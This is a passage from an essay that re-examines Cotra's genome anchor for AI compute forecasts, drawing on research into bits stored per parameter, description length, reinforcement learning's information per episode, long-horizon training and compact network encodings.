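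As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete strings. The average across models was about 3.6 bits per parameter, with a range of 2.9 to 4.2. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the models left nearly all of the extra precision unused.

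Both studies measured how much information gradient descent stored, and better training might store more. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They used random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the smallest network that memorised all of them.

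Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The network that memorised it had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. If those parameters held all the information, each would have to store about 150 bits, which is impossible for a 16-bit or 32-bit number. Most of the information must have been in the embedding table, which had 99 percent of all the parameters. Across the whole network, capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets. A much more thorough search therefore gave a figure close to Allen-Zhu and Li's, at least for these small networks.

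*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter, from a test in which small transformers memorised random labels.

A network with 750 million parameters can hold about 190 to 340 million bytes in its weights, at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. That is less than half the genome's storage capacity, but at least three times the 63 million bytes that the genome's functional part could hold. Just storing the 390 million bytes that a champion memoriser could take in over 20 years would require about 1.6 billion parameters at 2 bits each. On the architecture reading, the network would therefore have to store some of its memories outside its trained weights.

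### Description length

A network may hold much less information than its capacity allows. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed training networks to minimise the total number of bits needed to describe their weights and correct their errors. They added noise to the weights during training, so that a weight whose exact value didn't matter would take few bits to describe.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), the code describes the data as the network learns, without listing the weights at all. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of images, but only the sender has the labels:

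1. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure.
2. The sender encodes the first few labels using the network's predictions. These are poor, so each label takes many bits.
3. Both train their copies of the network on those labels.
4. The sender encodes the next few labels with the improved network, which takes fewer bits, and they continue until the receiver has all the labels.

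The receiver ends up with the same trained network as the sender, although the sender never sent any weights. Blier and Ollivier tested this method, called prequential coding, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Listing the labels directly would take about 200,000 bits. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, and the final network classified 99.5 percent of new digits correctly.

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a complete count would also include the training procedure. Counting the information in a genome raises a similar problem, because the genome needs cell machinery to read it, but the code for training a network is short compared with the weights of a large model.

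The 4,100 bits describe both the labels and the network. To isolate the network's share, researchers subtract the bits the finished network would need to encode the same data. Suppose four batches take 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits to encode during training, and the finished network could encode each in 4 bits. The network's share is then 24 − 16 = 8 bits. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains.

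Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this subtraction in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* but warn that it isn't rigorous, because both numbers are only upper limits on the true description lengths. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the idea a firmer basis by proving that a closely related quantity, the extra bits used during learning, is an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters. The proof assumes a code that takes into account which parameters the training algorithm is likely to produce from those inputs.

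Qiu and colleagues developed a much shorter code for language models, which they call requential coding. A student model generates many batches of training text from a shared random seed, so the receiver can generate the same batches. A teacher model, trained on real text, selects one batch, and the sender transmits only its position in the list. Sending the position takes few bits if the student and teacher make similar predictions. The student trains on the selected batch, and the process repeats. The receiver can rebuild the student exactly without having the teacher or the real text.

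For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this code used about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. Larger models needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss, despite having up to a hundred times as many parameters. Part of this reduction comes from the extra computation larger models do during decoding. The true description length may be lower, because the code also includes bits for anything the student learned and later forgot.

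Researchers can use these code lengths in a learning bound like the one behind the compression argument. If a network's loss always lies between 0 and Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + Δ × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where L is the network's description length in bits and n is the number of independent training examples. With L = 6e9, the storage capacity of the genome, keeping the last term below a tenth of Δ takes about 2.1e11 examples. As in the earlier bound, only the length of the code counts, not the number of parameters.

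Qiu and colleagues used a version of this bound for language models, whose training tokens aren't independent. The upper bound on loss for new text fell as they trained larger models on proportionally more text. It was also lower than the bound 4-bit quantisation would give even if rounding caused no errors.

This supports the data reading of the genome anchor, but a large network's description could still be much longer than a genome. At 1 bit per parameter, a network with 3e14 parameters would have a description 50,000 times as long as the genome's 6e9 bits. The data reading requires only that the long-horizon part of what the network learns be genome-sized, and nobody has measured that part separately.

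### Intrinsic dimension

Training a network with D parameters is a search through a space with D dimensions. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018), the search takes place in a random slice of that space with only d dimensions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ is the full list of D parameters, θ₀ is their random starting point and P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only z, a list of d numbers. The researchers increase d until the network does nearly as well as with ordinary training, for example 90 percent as well. The smallest d that works is the measured intrinsic dimension.

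If 1,000 parameters only have to satisfy ten independent equations, 990 directions are redundant and the intrinsic dimension is 10. In such a toy problem, Li and colleagues found that training succeeded once d, the number of free directions, reached 10. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that small networks learning to satisfy a physical equation also reached the same final loss with ten free directions as with all their parameters, though training took longer.

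A low intrinsic dimension also allows a short description of the trained weights, because the receiver can produce θ₀ and P from a random seed and the sender needs to send only the seed and the d numbers in z. But the measured dimension is an imperfect guide to the length of the shortest description. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that it depends on the training method and on how close to full performance the network is required to get. In the paper's experiments, removing most of a network's weights and retraining the rest often achieved a low loss with fewer free numbers than a random slice needed.

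The architecture reading could use the same method, with 750 million numbers in z and 3e14 parameters in the expanded network. P would have 2.3e23 entries. Multiplying it by z once would take about 4.5e23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the computation for one five-year data point, so the expansion wouldn't make training infeasible. But nobody knows whether the intrinsic dimension of a transformative model's task is anywhere near 750 million. Also, if reinforcement learning improves an already trained language model by adjusting very few parameters, that small number doesn't include the information the model had already learned.

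### Converting the genome to parameters

The genome holds 6e9 bits, so the equivalent number of parameters is 6e9 divided by the number of bits per parameter. The table gives the result for the whole genome and for the case where only a tenth of it is functional. The compute estimates scale Cotra's median of 3e33 FLOP using her exponent of 0.8.

| Bits per parameter | Basis | Parameters, whole genome | FLOP | Parameters, functional tenth | FLOP |
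|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16-bit storage | 3.8e8 | 1.7e33 | 3.8e7 | 2.7e32 |
| 8 | 8-bit storage, equivalent to Cotra's assumption | 7.5e8 | 3.0e33 | 7.5e7 | 4.8e32 |
| 4 | 4-bit storage | 1.5e9 | 5.2e33 | 1.5e8 | 8.3e32 |
| 3.6 | Memorised random strings | 1.7e9 | 5.7e33 | 1.7e8 | 9.0e32 |
| 2 | Memorised facts | 3.0e9 | 9.1e33 | 3.0e8 | 1.4e33 |
| 1 | Description length of language models | 6.0e9 | 1.6e34 | 6.0e8 | 2.5e33 |

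Assuming that each parameter holds 1 bit instead of 16 raises the estimated training compute about ninefold. Every parameter count in the table is still well within Cotra's range. Counting only functional DNA lowers her estimate, while using a realistic figure for how much information a parameter holds raises it. At 1 bit per parameter, the two corrections nearly cancel, giving 600 million parameters instead of 750 million. The choice of one parameter per byte is therefore not a serious weakness of the genome anchor.

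### Why codes of the same length can differ

A network could hold more bits than the genome and still be unable to do a comparable job, contrary to what the conversion assumes. For example, at 2 bits per parameter, someone could fill a network of 750 million parameters with facts about 30 million invented people. The network would contain about three times as much information as the functional genome could hold, but it would be useless for almost everything except looking up those people.

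Two searches over codes of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. Basareh and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same facts and network design but tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier researchers had done. Ten times as many facts then required a network five to six times as wide. When they tuned all the settings, the same increase added only about six units to the width, and no network was wider than about 20 units. Evolution and gradient descent differ far more than these two searches, so the genome's length is weak evidence about how easily gradient descent could find an equally short code.

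A code's usefulness also depends on how much computation its reader can do. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a real counterpart to Zador's one-line instruction for finding a strong Go player. It learned chess from the rules and games against itself, but needed thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, that takes such limits into account. For data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

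length of P + average number of bits needed to encode X using P

among programs that run within the limit. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of X, the structure that an observer with that much computation can extract. The bits still needed to encode X measure how random the data look to the same observer. In a large set of small images, more than 99 percent of the information was random in this sense. The same amount of text had more structure, but even there it was a tiny share of the total.

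Their experiments with rows of on-off cells show how much the time limit matters. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a rule that, like Rule 110, takes only eight bits to specify. Under one rule, the models quickly learned a simple pattern. Under another, the result looked random and they learned almost nothing. Under Rule 54, they kept improving and picked up a lot of structure. A predictor without time to run every step may therefore need a much longer program than the rule.

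In another experiment with Rule 54, one model predicted the final row directly and another worked through the intermediate steps. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its program grew longer as it learned more about the patterns. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook the direct model with a much shorter program, probably because it had learned the rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

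The architecture reading depends on this kind of trade, in which a lot of computation makes a short code useful. But Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden shortening as unusual. For natural data and realistic amounts of computation, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, which makes the best program longer. So a developer who gives a 750-million-parameter network as much computation as a brain can't assume that the extra computation will make up for the network's small size.

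## The genome as a limit on how much long-horizon training is needed

Cotra found the data reading of the genome anchor more plausible than the architecture reading. On the data reading, an ordinary large network learns mostly from short examples, and the genome's size is used only to estimate how many years-long examples it also needs.

The estimate depends on where human abilities came from. Evolution provides feedback about once per lifetime, and the information gained from it had to fit into the genome's 6e9 bits. People learn the rest during their own lives, mostly from feedback that arrives within seconds, hours or days. Few people see how more than a handful of their decisions turn out ten years later, so they can't learn much from feedback that slow. If a transformative model's learning is divided similarly, the part that depends on feedback that takes years to arrive should be no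 larger than a genome.

Laws, customs and sciences also record the results of decisions over centuries, but a model can learn those from text, so they don't have to add to the long-horizon training.

### A mixed training run

The cost of such a run has two parts:

1. By Cotra's formula, a network with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 data points. If each lasts one subjective second, they add up to 6.5e14 subjective seconds.
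2. The network also needs one long data point for each of the genome's 7.5e8 bytes. At the genome anchor's typical length of 1.7e8 subjective seconds, these add up to about 1.3e17.
3. The total is still about 1.3e17 subjective seconds. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 1.3e33 FLOP, a little under half of Cotra's median.

Only about one data point in 870,000 is long, but the long ones take 99.5 percent of the computation. The average horizon is about 200 seconds, which is within Cotra's range for the short-horizon neural network, even though no data point in the mix lasts close to 200 seconds.

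The second step is the weak one. Cotra used one data point per byte in a rough estimate for a mouse-like model, while her scaling formula gives 28. The table shows how the total changes with the number of long data points.

| Long data points | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1e10 | Cotra's formula for 7.5e8 parameters | 3.6e34 | 1.5 hours |
| 7.5e8 | One per byte of the genome | 1.3e33 | 200 seconds |
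| 6.3e7 | One per byte of the functional genome | 1.1e32 | 17 seconds |
| 3.8e6 | Long and short examples cost the same | 1.3e31 | 2 seconds |
| 3.6e5 | One per byte of single-letter changes in functional DNA since the split from chimpanzees | 7e30 | 1.1 seconds |

With fewer than about 4 million long examples, the genome anchor turns into the short-horizon hypothesis, because training on the short examples then takes more compute than training on the long ones.

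The calculation also assumes that the model runs throughout every long example. Cotra points out that the model may only have to act at the beginning, after which the consequences unfold without further action from it. If it acted for one subjective day and a simulation that needed little compute covered the next five years, training on the long examples would take no more compute than training on day-long ones.

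### Three views of how horizons mix

Cotra had heard three accounts of how short and long examples would combine in a real training run.

On the first view, a model learns nearly everything it needs from short examples. Learning to predict text or video gives it concepts that it can use for almost anything, so it needs very little further training on long tasks.

On the second view, long examples use most of the training compute because a substantial share of the data, such as 1 or 10 percent, has to be long. If 1 percent of the 6.5e14 data points lasted 1.7e8 seconds each, training would take 1.1e37 FLOP. Cotra treats the data reading as a variant of this view. Long examples still use most of the compute, but the genome's size determines their number, and they make up about 0.0001 percent of the data.

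On the third view, skills carry over imperfectly from short timescales to longer ones. A fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains has a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. The 200-second average from the mixed run corresponds to a q between 0.83 and 0.84, so this view can produce nearly the same estimate without using the genome.

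Cotra leaned towards the second view when she began her report but ended up very uncertain. She also gives a toy example of how the long part could be small. A simulated robot has to learn to control a complicated body, and it gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk takes a lot of data, but each attempt gives feedback almost at once. Learning which way to walk takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but there is only one simple fact to find out. If the robot needs N short data points and M long ones, the average horizon is

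(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million short data points and ten long ones, that is 1.1 steps. Cotra suggested the genome's modest size may be a hint that real long-horizon skills are like this too, though she didn't know how well the robot represents real training.

### How much one episode can teach

Developers now train language models in stages with different horizons. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then works through whole tasks, such as maths problems, and often gets a single score at the end. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post based on work at Epoch AI, suggests estimating the computation for each stage separately, using that stage's horizon. The data reading does this with two stages. The post's author had not tested the approach and doubted that anyone could measure a task's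 horizon accurately enough for forecasting.

The second stage seems to put little information into the network. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. In policy-gradient training, the usual kind, the computer finds the direction of weight changes that would make the model's answer more likely, then multiplies it by how far the answer's score was above or below the average. The computer can work out the direction without knowing the score, so all the information about what counts as a good answer is in that one number. If the score is just right or wrong, an episode supplies at most about one bit, regardless of the length of the answer or the size of the network.

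The article tests this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's weights and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + γBA

W is one of the network's weight matrices, A and B are much smaller matrices, and γ is a fixed scale. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

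One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. That makes 320,000 episodes, which provide at most about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 correction to the whole model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information, and training it worked as well as training all 8 billion. The researchers chose Llama over Qwen, a rival family from the Chinese company Alibaba, because Qwen's pretraining data had improved its maths.

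By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, supplied at most 670,000 bytes, less than a thousandth of the genome's capacity. Pretraining supplies far more information. Text typically holds about one bit per token for a trained model, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4's training data at about 1e13 tokens. That would be up to 1e13 bits, although a model keeps only part of it.

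A limit of one bit per episode explains why training would need a particular number of long examples, which the data reading alone did not. If the hard part takes 6e9 bits, the model needs at least 6e9 years-long episodes, or eight per byte, and training would take about 1e34 FLOP. If the hard part takes only the 5.1e8 bits that the functional genome can hold, the minimum falls to about 9e32 FLOP. Cotra's median lies between these two figures.

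Real training would probably get less than one bit per episode, because a result that is nearly always the same carries little information. If a model succeeds half the time, each result carries one bit. At a success rate of 1 percent, it carries 0.08 bits on average, at 0.1 percent it carries about 0.01, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing. The blog post *bits per sample* argues that reinforcement learning yields far less than one bit per episode for most of training. The problem would be worst for years-long tasks that a beginner almost always fails.

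Other kinds of training could extract much more information per episode. Thinking Machines Lab warns that the limit may hold only for policy gradients, since a model that also learns to predict its observations could gain information throughout an episode. At a human reading speed, five subjective years come to about 500 million tokens. A model that learned from every token would need far fewer episodes than one that learned only from the score at the end.

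### Reasoning from 13 trained parameters

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, even a rank-1 correction may be more than it needs. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, a method that can train as few as one number. It finds the main directions in which each frozen weight matrix acts and uses a few fixed random patterns to change how those directions combine. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and many matrices can share the same strengths. This resembles training a network in a random slice of its parameter space, except that the network has already learned a great deal.

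The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They trained it further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems, going through the set three times with four attempts per problem. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. Training on worked solutions instead of scores reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. The researchers think this is because a model learning to copy solutions has to absorb every detail, relevant or not.

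They also trained on harder problems and tested the models on six sets of maths questions. The table shows average scores for two Qwen models and what share of the gain from training all parameters each smaller update achieved.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average score | Share of full gain | Qwen2.5-7B-Math, average score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% | 37.2 | 0% |
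| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

The scores for no training and for full training come from an earlier paper, so the shares are approximate. The main result also depends on the starting score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76 percent on GSM8K before training in the first experiment, but 88 percent in the second set of results, where training 13 parameters raised it to 92 percent. Prompts and answer formats can shift such scores, and part of the 15-point gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

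Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and they barely improved when trained with fewer than five parameters. *Tina* (2025), an earlier project that used LoRA to train small reasoning models, also started from a model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model.

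The 26 bytes don't support the architecture reading, because they are useless without the 7.6 billion parameters already trained. The data reading, however, assumes that the small amount of information is added to a model that has already been trained. In the experiments, larger models also needed fewer parameters trained in this last stage to get close to their best performance. If that trend continued up to 3e14 parameters, the last stage might need far less than a genome's worth of information.

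But these were maths problems with answers of at most 4,096 tokens, about 20 subjective minutes. They can't show how much a model must learn to run a company or a research programme for years, and pretraining may cover those skills much less well than maths. With so few numbers to set, developers might not need gradients. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) fine-tunes language models with Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings and uses the results to choose the next ones. This kind of search could be useful if no one could calculate a gradient through a years-long episode.

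### Does a longer horizon require more data?

In Cotra's formula, the total experience needed for training is proportional to the horizon. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested this in a toy task. A network labelled one handwritten digit per step and immediately got a point if the label was right. Each point depended only on the latest label, but the researchers made the learning algorithm credit earlier labels too, with weights that faded over a horizon of h steps. They varied h from 1 to 256. A longer horizon spread the credit over more irrelevant labels, which made each update noisier.

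They predicted from theory that the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy would follow a straight line:

labels needed = a + b × h

Here a is the experience the task would take with no delay in assigning credit, and b is the extra experience needed for each step of horizon. The experience needed for 99 percent accuracy fitted such a line closely, though less well for short horizons and large networks. If a is 100 and b is 1, raising the horizon from 1 to 10 increases the requirement by only 9 percent, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it about nine times as large. Cotra's proportional rule is therefore roughly right for very long horizons and too pessimistic for short ones.

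The experiment left out most of what makes long tasks hard. The digits were independent, so no choice affected what came next, and the network never had to explore or wait for a rare reward. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether a would ever be negligible in realistic tasks. They found that a network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with the shortest horizon, and they thought longer horizons were a plausible cause.

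Later work has made reinforcement learning more predictable but hasn't settled the effect of the horizon. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two games and accurately predicted the results of runs with up to a hundred times more computation. The best network size grew roughly as the 0.43 or 0.44 power of the training compute, so a network ten times as large, measured by its computation per frame, should get about 20 times as much experience. Under Cotra's exponent of 0.8, it would get about 6 times as much. Zheng and colleagues' laws have no term for the horizon. In one game, the best size didn't rise steadily with compute, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

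If laws like these applied to the long stage of training, the data reading would fail, because the number of long examples needed would depend on the size of the whole network. Training would then take the 1e39 FLOP calculated earlier for a full-sized network with multi-year data points. But the networks in these experiments learned their games from scratch. The TinyLoRA results suggest the opposite for pretrained models, since a larger network needed a smaller update. It is still unknown how many years-long episodes a pretrained model needs, and extrapolating from networks trained from scratch can't settle it.

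### Training on subjective months

In published examples of training on long tasks, the tasks last hours. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes training on records of software projects in which a model makes a chain of related changes. Lengthening the records from about 59,000 to 85,000 tokens, or from five to seven subjective hours, improved performance on long tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes adjusting the length of training interactions to the model's competence instead of always allowing the maximum.

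Tests already run much longer. In Vending-Bench, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). That is more than two subjective months, although the individual decisions are simple. It is unclear whether any developer has *trained* a model on episodes that long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says major labs don't usually publish how many tokens their training episodes take.

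Models may also get better at long tasks without long training episodes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that larger models can carry out more consecutive steps of a task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple explanation. If a task has n independent steps and a model fails each with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it can complete half the time therefore has about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lengthens that task from 69 steps to 693, even if all the training was on single steps.

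This favours Cotra's first view, that models can learn nearly everything they need from short examples, and would make even a genome-sized amount of long-horizon training unnecessary. But this holds only if someone can tell at each step whether the model got it right. A manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year, and practice on single steps won't help unless the training data already show which choices turned out well.

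## Networks with few parameters and much computation

On the architecture reading, a transformative model would have about 750 million learned parameters and use each of them nearly seven million times per subjective second. Cotra doubted that researchers could build one within a few years, because they would need to know much more about brains, they would already be using such designs if the designs saved computation, and gradient descent might not search them well.

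Researchers have since tested small designs that generate a large network from a compact code, and others that run one small network repeatedly.

### Generating a large network from a small one

Zador and three colleagues built an artificial genomic bottleneck, which they describe in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A large "p-network" (p for phenotype) does the task, and small "g-networks" (g for genome) generate its weights. To recognise handwritten digits, they used a p-network with 784 inputs, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 636,010 parameters. The method works like this:

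1. Each unit in the p-network gets a label of ten binary digits. For an input pixel, the label gives its row and column.
2. A g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them.
3. The p-network starts with random weights and trains on 10,000 images in the usual way.
4. The g-networks train to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels. They are too small to memorise every weight, so they have to find patterns.
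5. The g-networks generate a complete set of weights for the p-network, which then trains again. After 500 rounds, the g-networks alone are enough to rebuild a working p-network.

The table shows the p-network's accuracy immediately after the g-networks generate it and the accuracy of the same design after ordinary training. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

| Task | p-network parameters | g-network parameters | Compression | Accuracy as generated | Accuracy with ordinary training |
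|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance. The g-networks had therefore encoded which units to connect strongly, not just the typical range of weights.

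The method also worked for video games. A network with 3.3 million parameters, compressed about 3,500-fold, played BeamRider almost as well as a fully trained one. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. With ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as gliding on its back. Networks generated from a 4.9-fold smaller code made the cheetah run normally, and they adapted faster when gravity was increased by half.

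Results were mixed when the researchers reused a code for a new task. A network starting from the code for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with a random start. But the code for CIFAR-10 photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the trained weights worked equally well but required transferring 92 times as many numbers. Most of the benefit seems to come from general features in the early layers, since reusing only the last two layers slowed learning.

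However, the compressed CIFAR-10 networks didn't learn any faster than randomly initialised ones. They started with higher accuracy, then improved along the same curve. The code didn't give them the more efficient way of learning that Cotra thinks a transformative model needs.

The compression ratios also depend on how oversized the original networks were. The researchers note that deleting weights alone can remove 90 percent of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy.

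### Wiring rules modelled on development

Neurons recognise suitable partners partly by the proteins on their surfaces. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* gives a simple model of this, in which each neuron has a binary label and a rule connects groups of neurons whose labels share certain digits. For example, five digits can label 32 neurons, and a rule might connect every neuron whose label starts with 101 to every neuron whose label starts with 110. Each group has four neurons, so the rule makes 16 connections. With 20-digit labels, there would be about a million neurons, and the same rule would make 17 billion connections.

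Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, turned such rules into a form that gradient descent can train:

W = X₁ × O × X₂ᵀ

W is the table of weights between two layers. X₁ and X₂ list how strongly each unit in those layers expresses each gene, and O lists how strongly each pair of genes interacts. Suppose a unit in one layer expresses only gene A, at a level of 0.5, and a unit in the other expresses only gene B, at a level of 2. If the interaction between A and B is 3, the weight between the two units is 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3. Training adjusts the expression levels and interactions, which determine the weights.

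This saves few parameters if every unit has its own list of expression levels. A one-layer digit classifier with 7,840 weights reached 93 percent accuracy, and a code had to be 90 percent as large to match it. Barabási and colleagues placed the units on a grid and made each gene's expression fade with distance from a centre. Each gene then needs three numbers per layer, however many units there are. For a network with about 622,000 weights, this code reached over 80 percent accuracy with roughly 160 parameters, a 4,000-fold compression.

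For that network, the developmental rules did no better than a non-biological code that built the weights by mixing fixed random patterns. This comparison is a version of the intrinsic dimension test, and it suggests that the extreme compression is possible mainly because recognising digits is easy. On CIFAR-10, wiring rules for an older image network reached 52.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50.6 percent for the standard version with about as many parameters. Both are far below the 89 percent that Zador's group got from a larger network.

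Another of their experiments is closer to the genome anchor, because the outer loop selected for learning ability. In each task, a network received one example of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, made two training updates and then had to classify new examples. The outer loop adjusted the wiring rules so that the networks they generated would classify well after those two updates.

| Code | Approximate parameters | Accuracy |
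|---|---|---|
| Every starting weight set directly | 1.2 million | 89.5% |
| Wiring rules, 10-fold compression | 120,000 | 90.5% |
| Wiring rules, 25-fold compression | 49,000 | 89.3% |
| Spatial wiring rules, 500-fold compression | 2,500 | 86.1% |
| Spatial wiring rules, 1,000-fold compression | 1,200 | 83.2% |

About 1,200 numbers can set up a network of 1.2 million weights that learns new characters from one example each. This supports the architecture reading better than compressing a network already trained on its task does. But people wrote the learning rule, and the network learned for only two updates.

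The experiment also bears on the genome anchor's assumption that a smaller code needs less training data. The compressed networks needed more training batches than the uncompressed one to reach their best accuracy. The uncompressed network then began to overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and got worse at new ones, while the compressed networks didn't decline after their peak.

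### Generating connections between copied modules

A genome can also save space by using the same circuit many times. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) combined this reuse with a g-network. The network received a stream of ones and zeros. One task was to report whether the last n digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the other was to report whether the latest digit matched the one n steps earlier.

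The network started with one module of 20 to 80 units. Once it exceeded 98 percent accuracy for n = 2, the researchers added a copy of the module to handle n = 3, and so on up to at least n = 40. The copies kept the same internal weights, but the connections between modules still had to be learned. A g-network generated each connection from three inputs: the sending unit, the receiving unit and the module's position in the chain.

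With 80 units per module and n = 40, there are about 243,000 connections between modules. The g-network that generates them has about 3,000 parameters, by a rough count from its layer sizes, and adding another module barely increases that number. The generated connections were very similar from one module to the next, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained connections. With small modules, the generated networks were also more robust to random changes to their weights.

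These tasks suit repetition unusually well. Checking whether 11 digits contain an odd number of ones takes the same operation as checking 10 digits, applied once more. The cortex has similar wiring in many areas, but it's unclear how much of a transformative model's work would divide into near-identical steps.

### A small network that solves puzzles

A network can also use a lot of computation by running the same layers repeatedly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned hard puzzles from about a thousand examples, without earlier training on text. The model had 27 million parameters in two networks that updated at different speeds, a design its creators justified by analogy with the brain. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which had 5 to 7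 million parameters for most tasks.

The model keeps a proposed answer and a set of working notes, both stored as lists of numbers. It updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. It does this three times per round, which takes 21 passes through the network, and carries the answer and notes into the next round. During training, the computer compares the answer with the correct solution after each round. At test time, the model runs for 16 rounds, or 336 passes.

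The table compares the model's best score on each test with three other scores. DeepSeek R1 is a language model with 671 billion parameters. The ordinary network predicts the answer in a single pass. In the two ARC-AGI tests, the task is to find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids.

| Test | Tiny Recursive Model | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Ordinary network, 27 million parameters | DeepSeek R1 |
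|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 87.4% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Maze-Hard | 85.3% | 74.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 40.3% | 21.0% | 15.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The small network's advantage over large models is narrow, because the network trained specifically on each type of puzzle and can't do anything else. One language model in the paper's comparison, Grok 4, also did better on both ARC tests, scoring 66.7 and 16.0 percent. The design that did best on Sudoku scored zero on mazes, which required a different kind of layer.

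On the ARC tests, the usual count of 7 million parameters also omits a separate list of numbers that the model learns for every version of every puzzle. With 512 numbers per list, 960 puzzles and 1,000 altered versions of each, these lists would add about 490 million parameters, 70 times as many as the network itself has.

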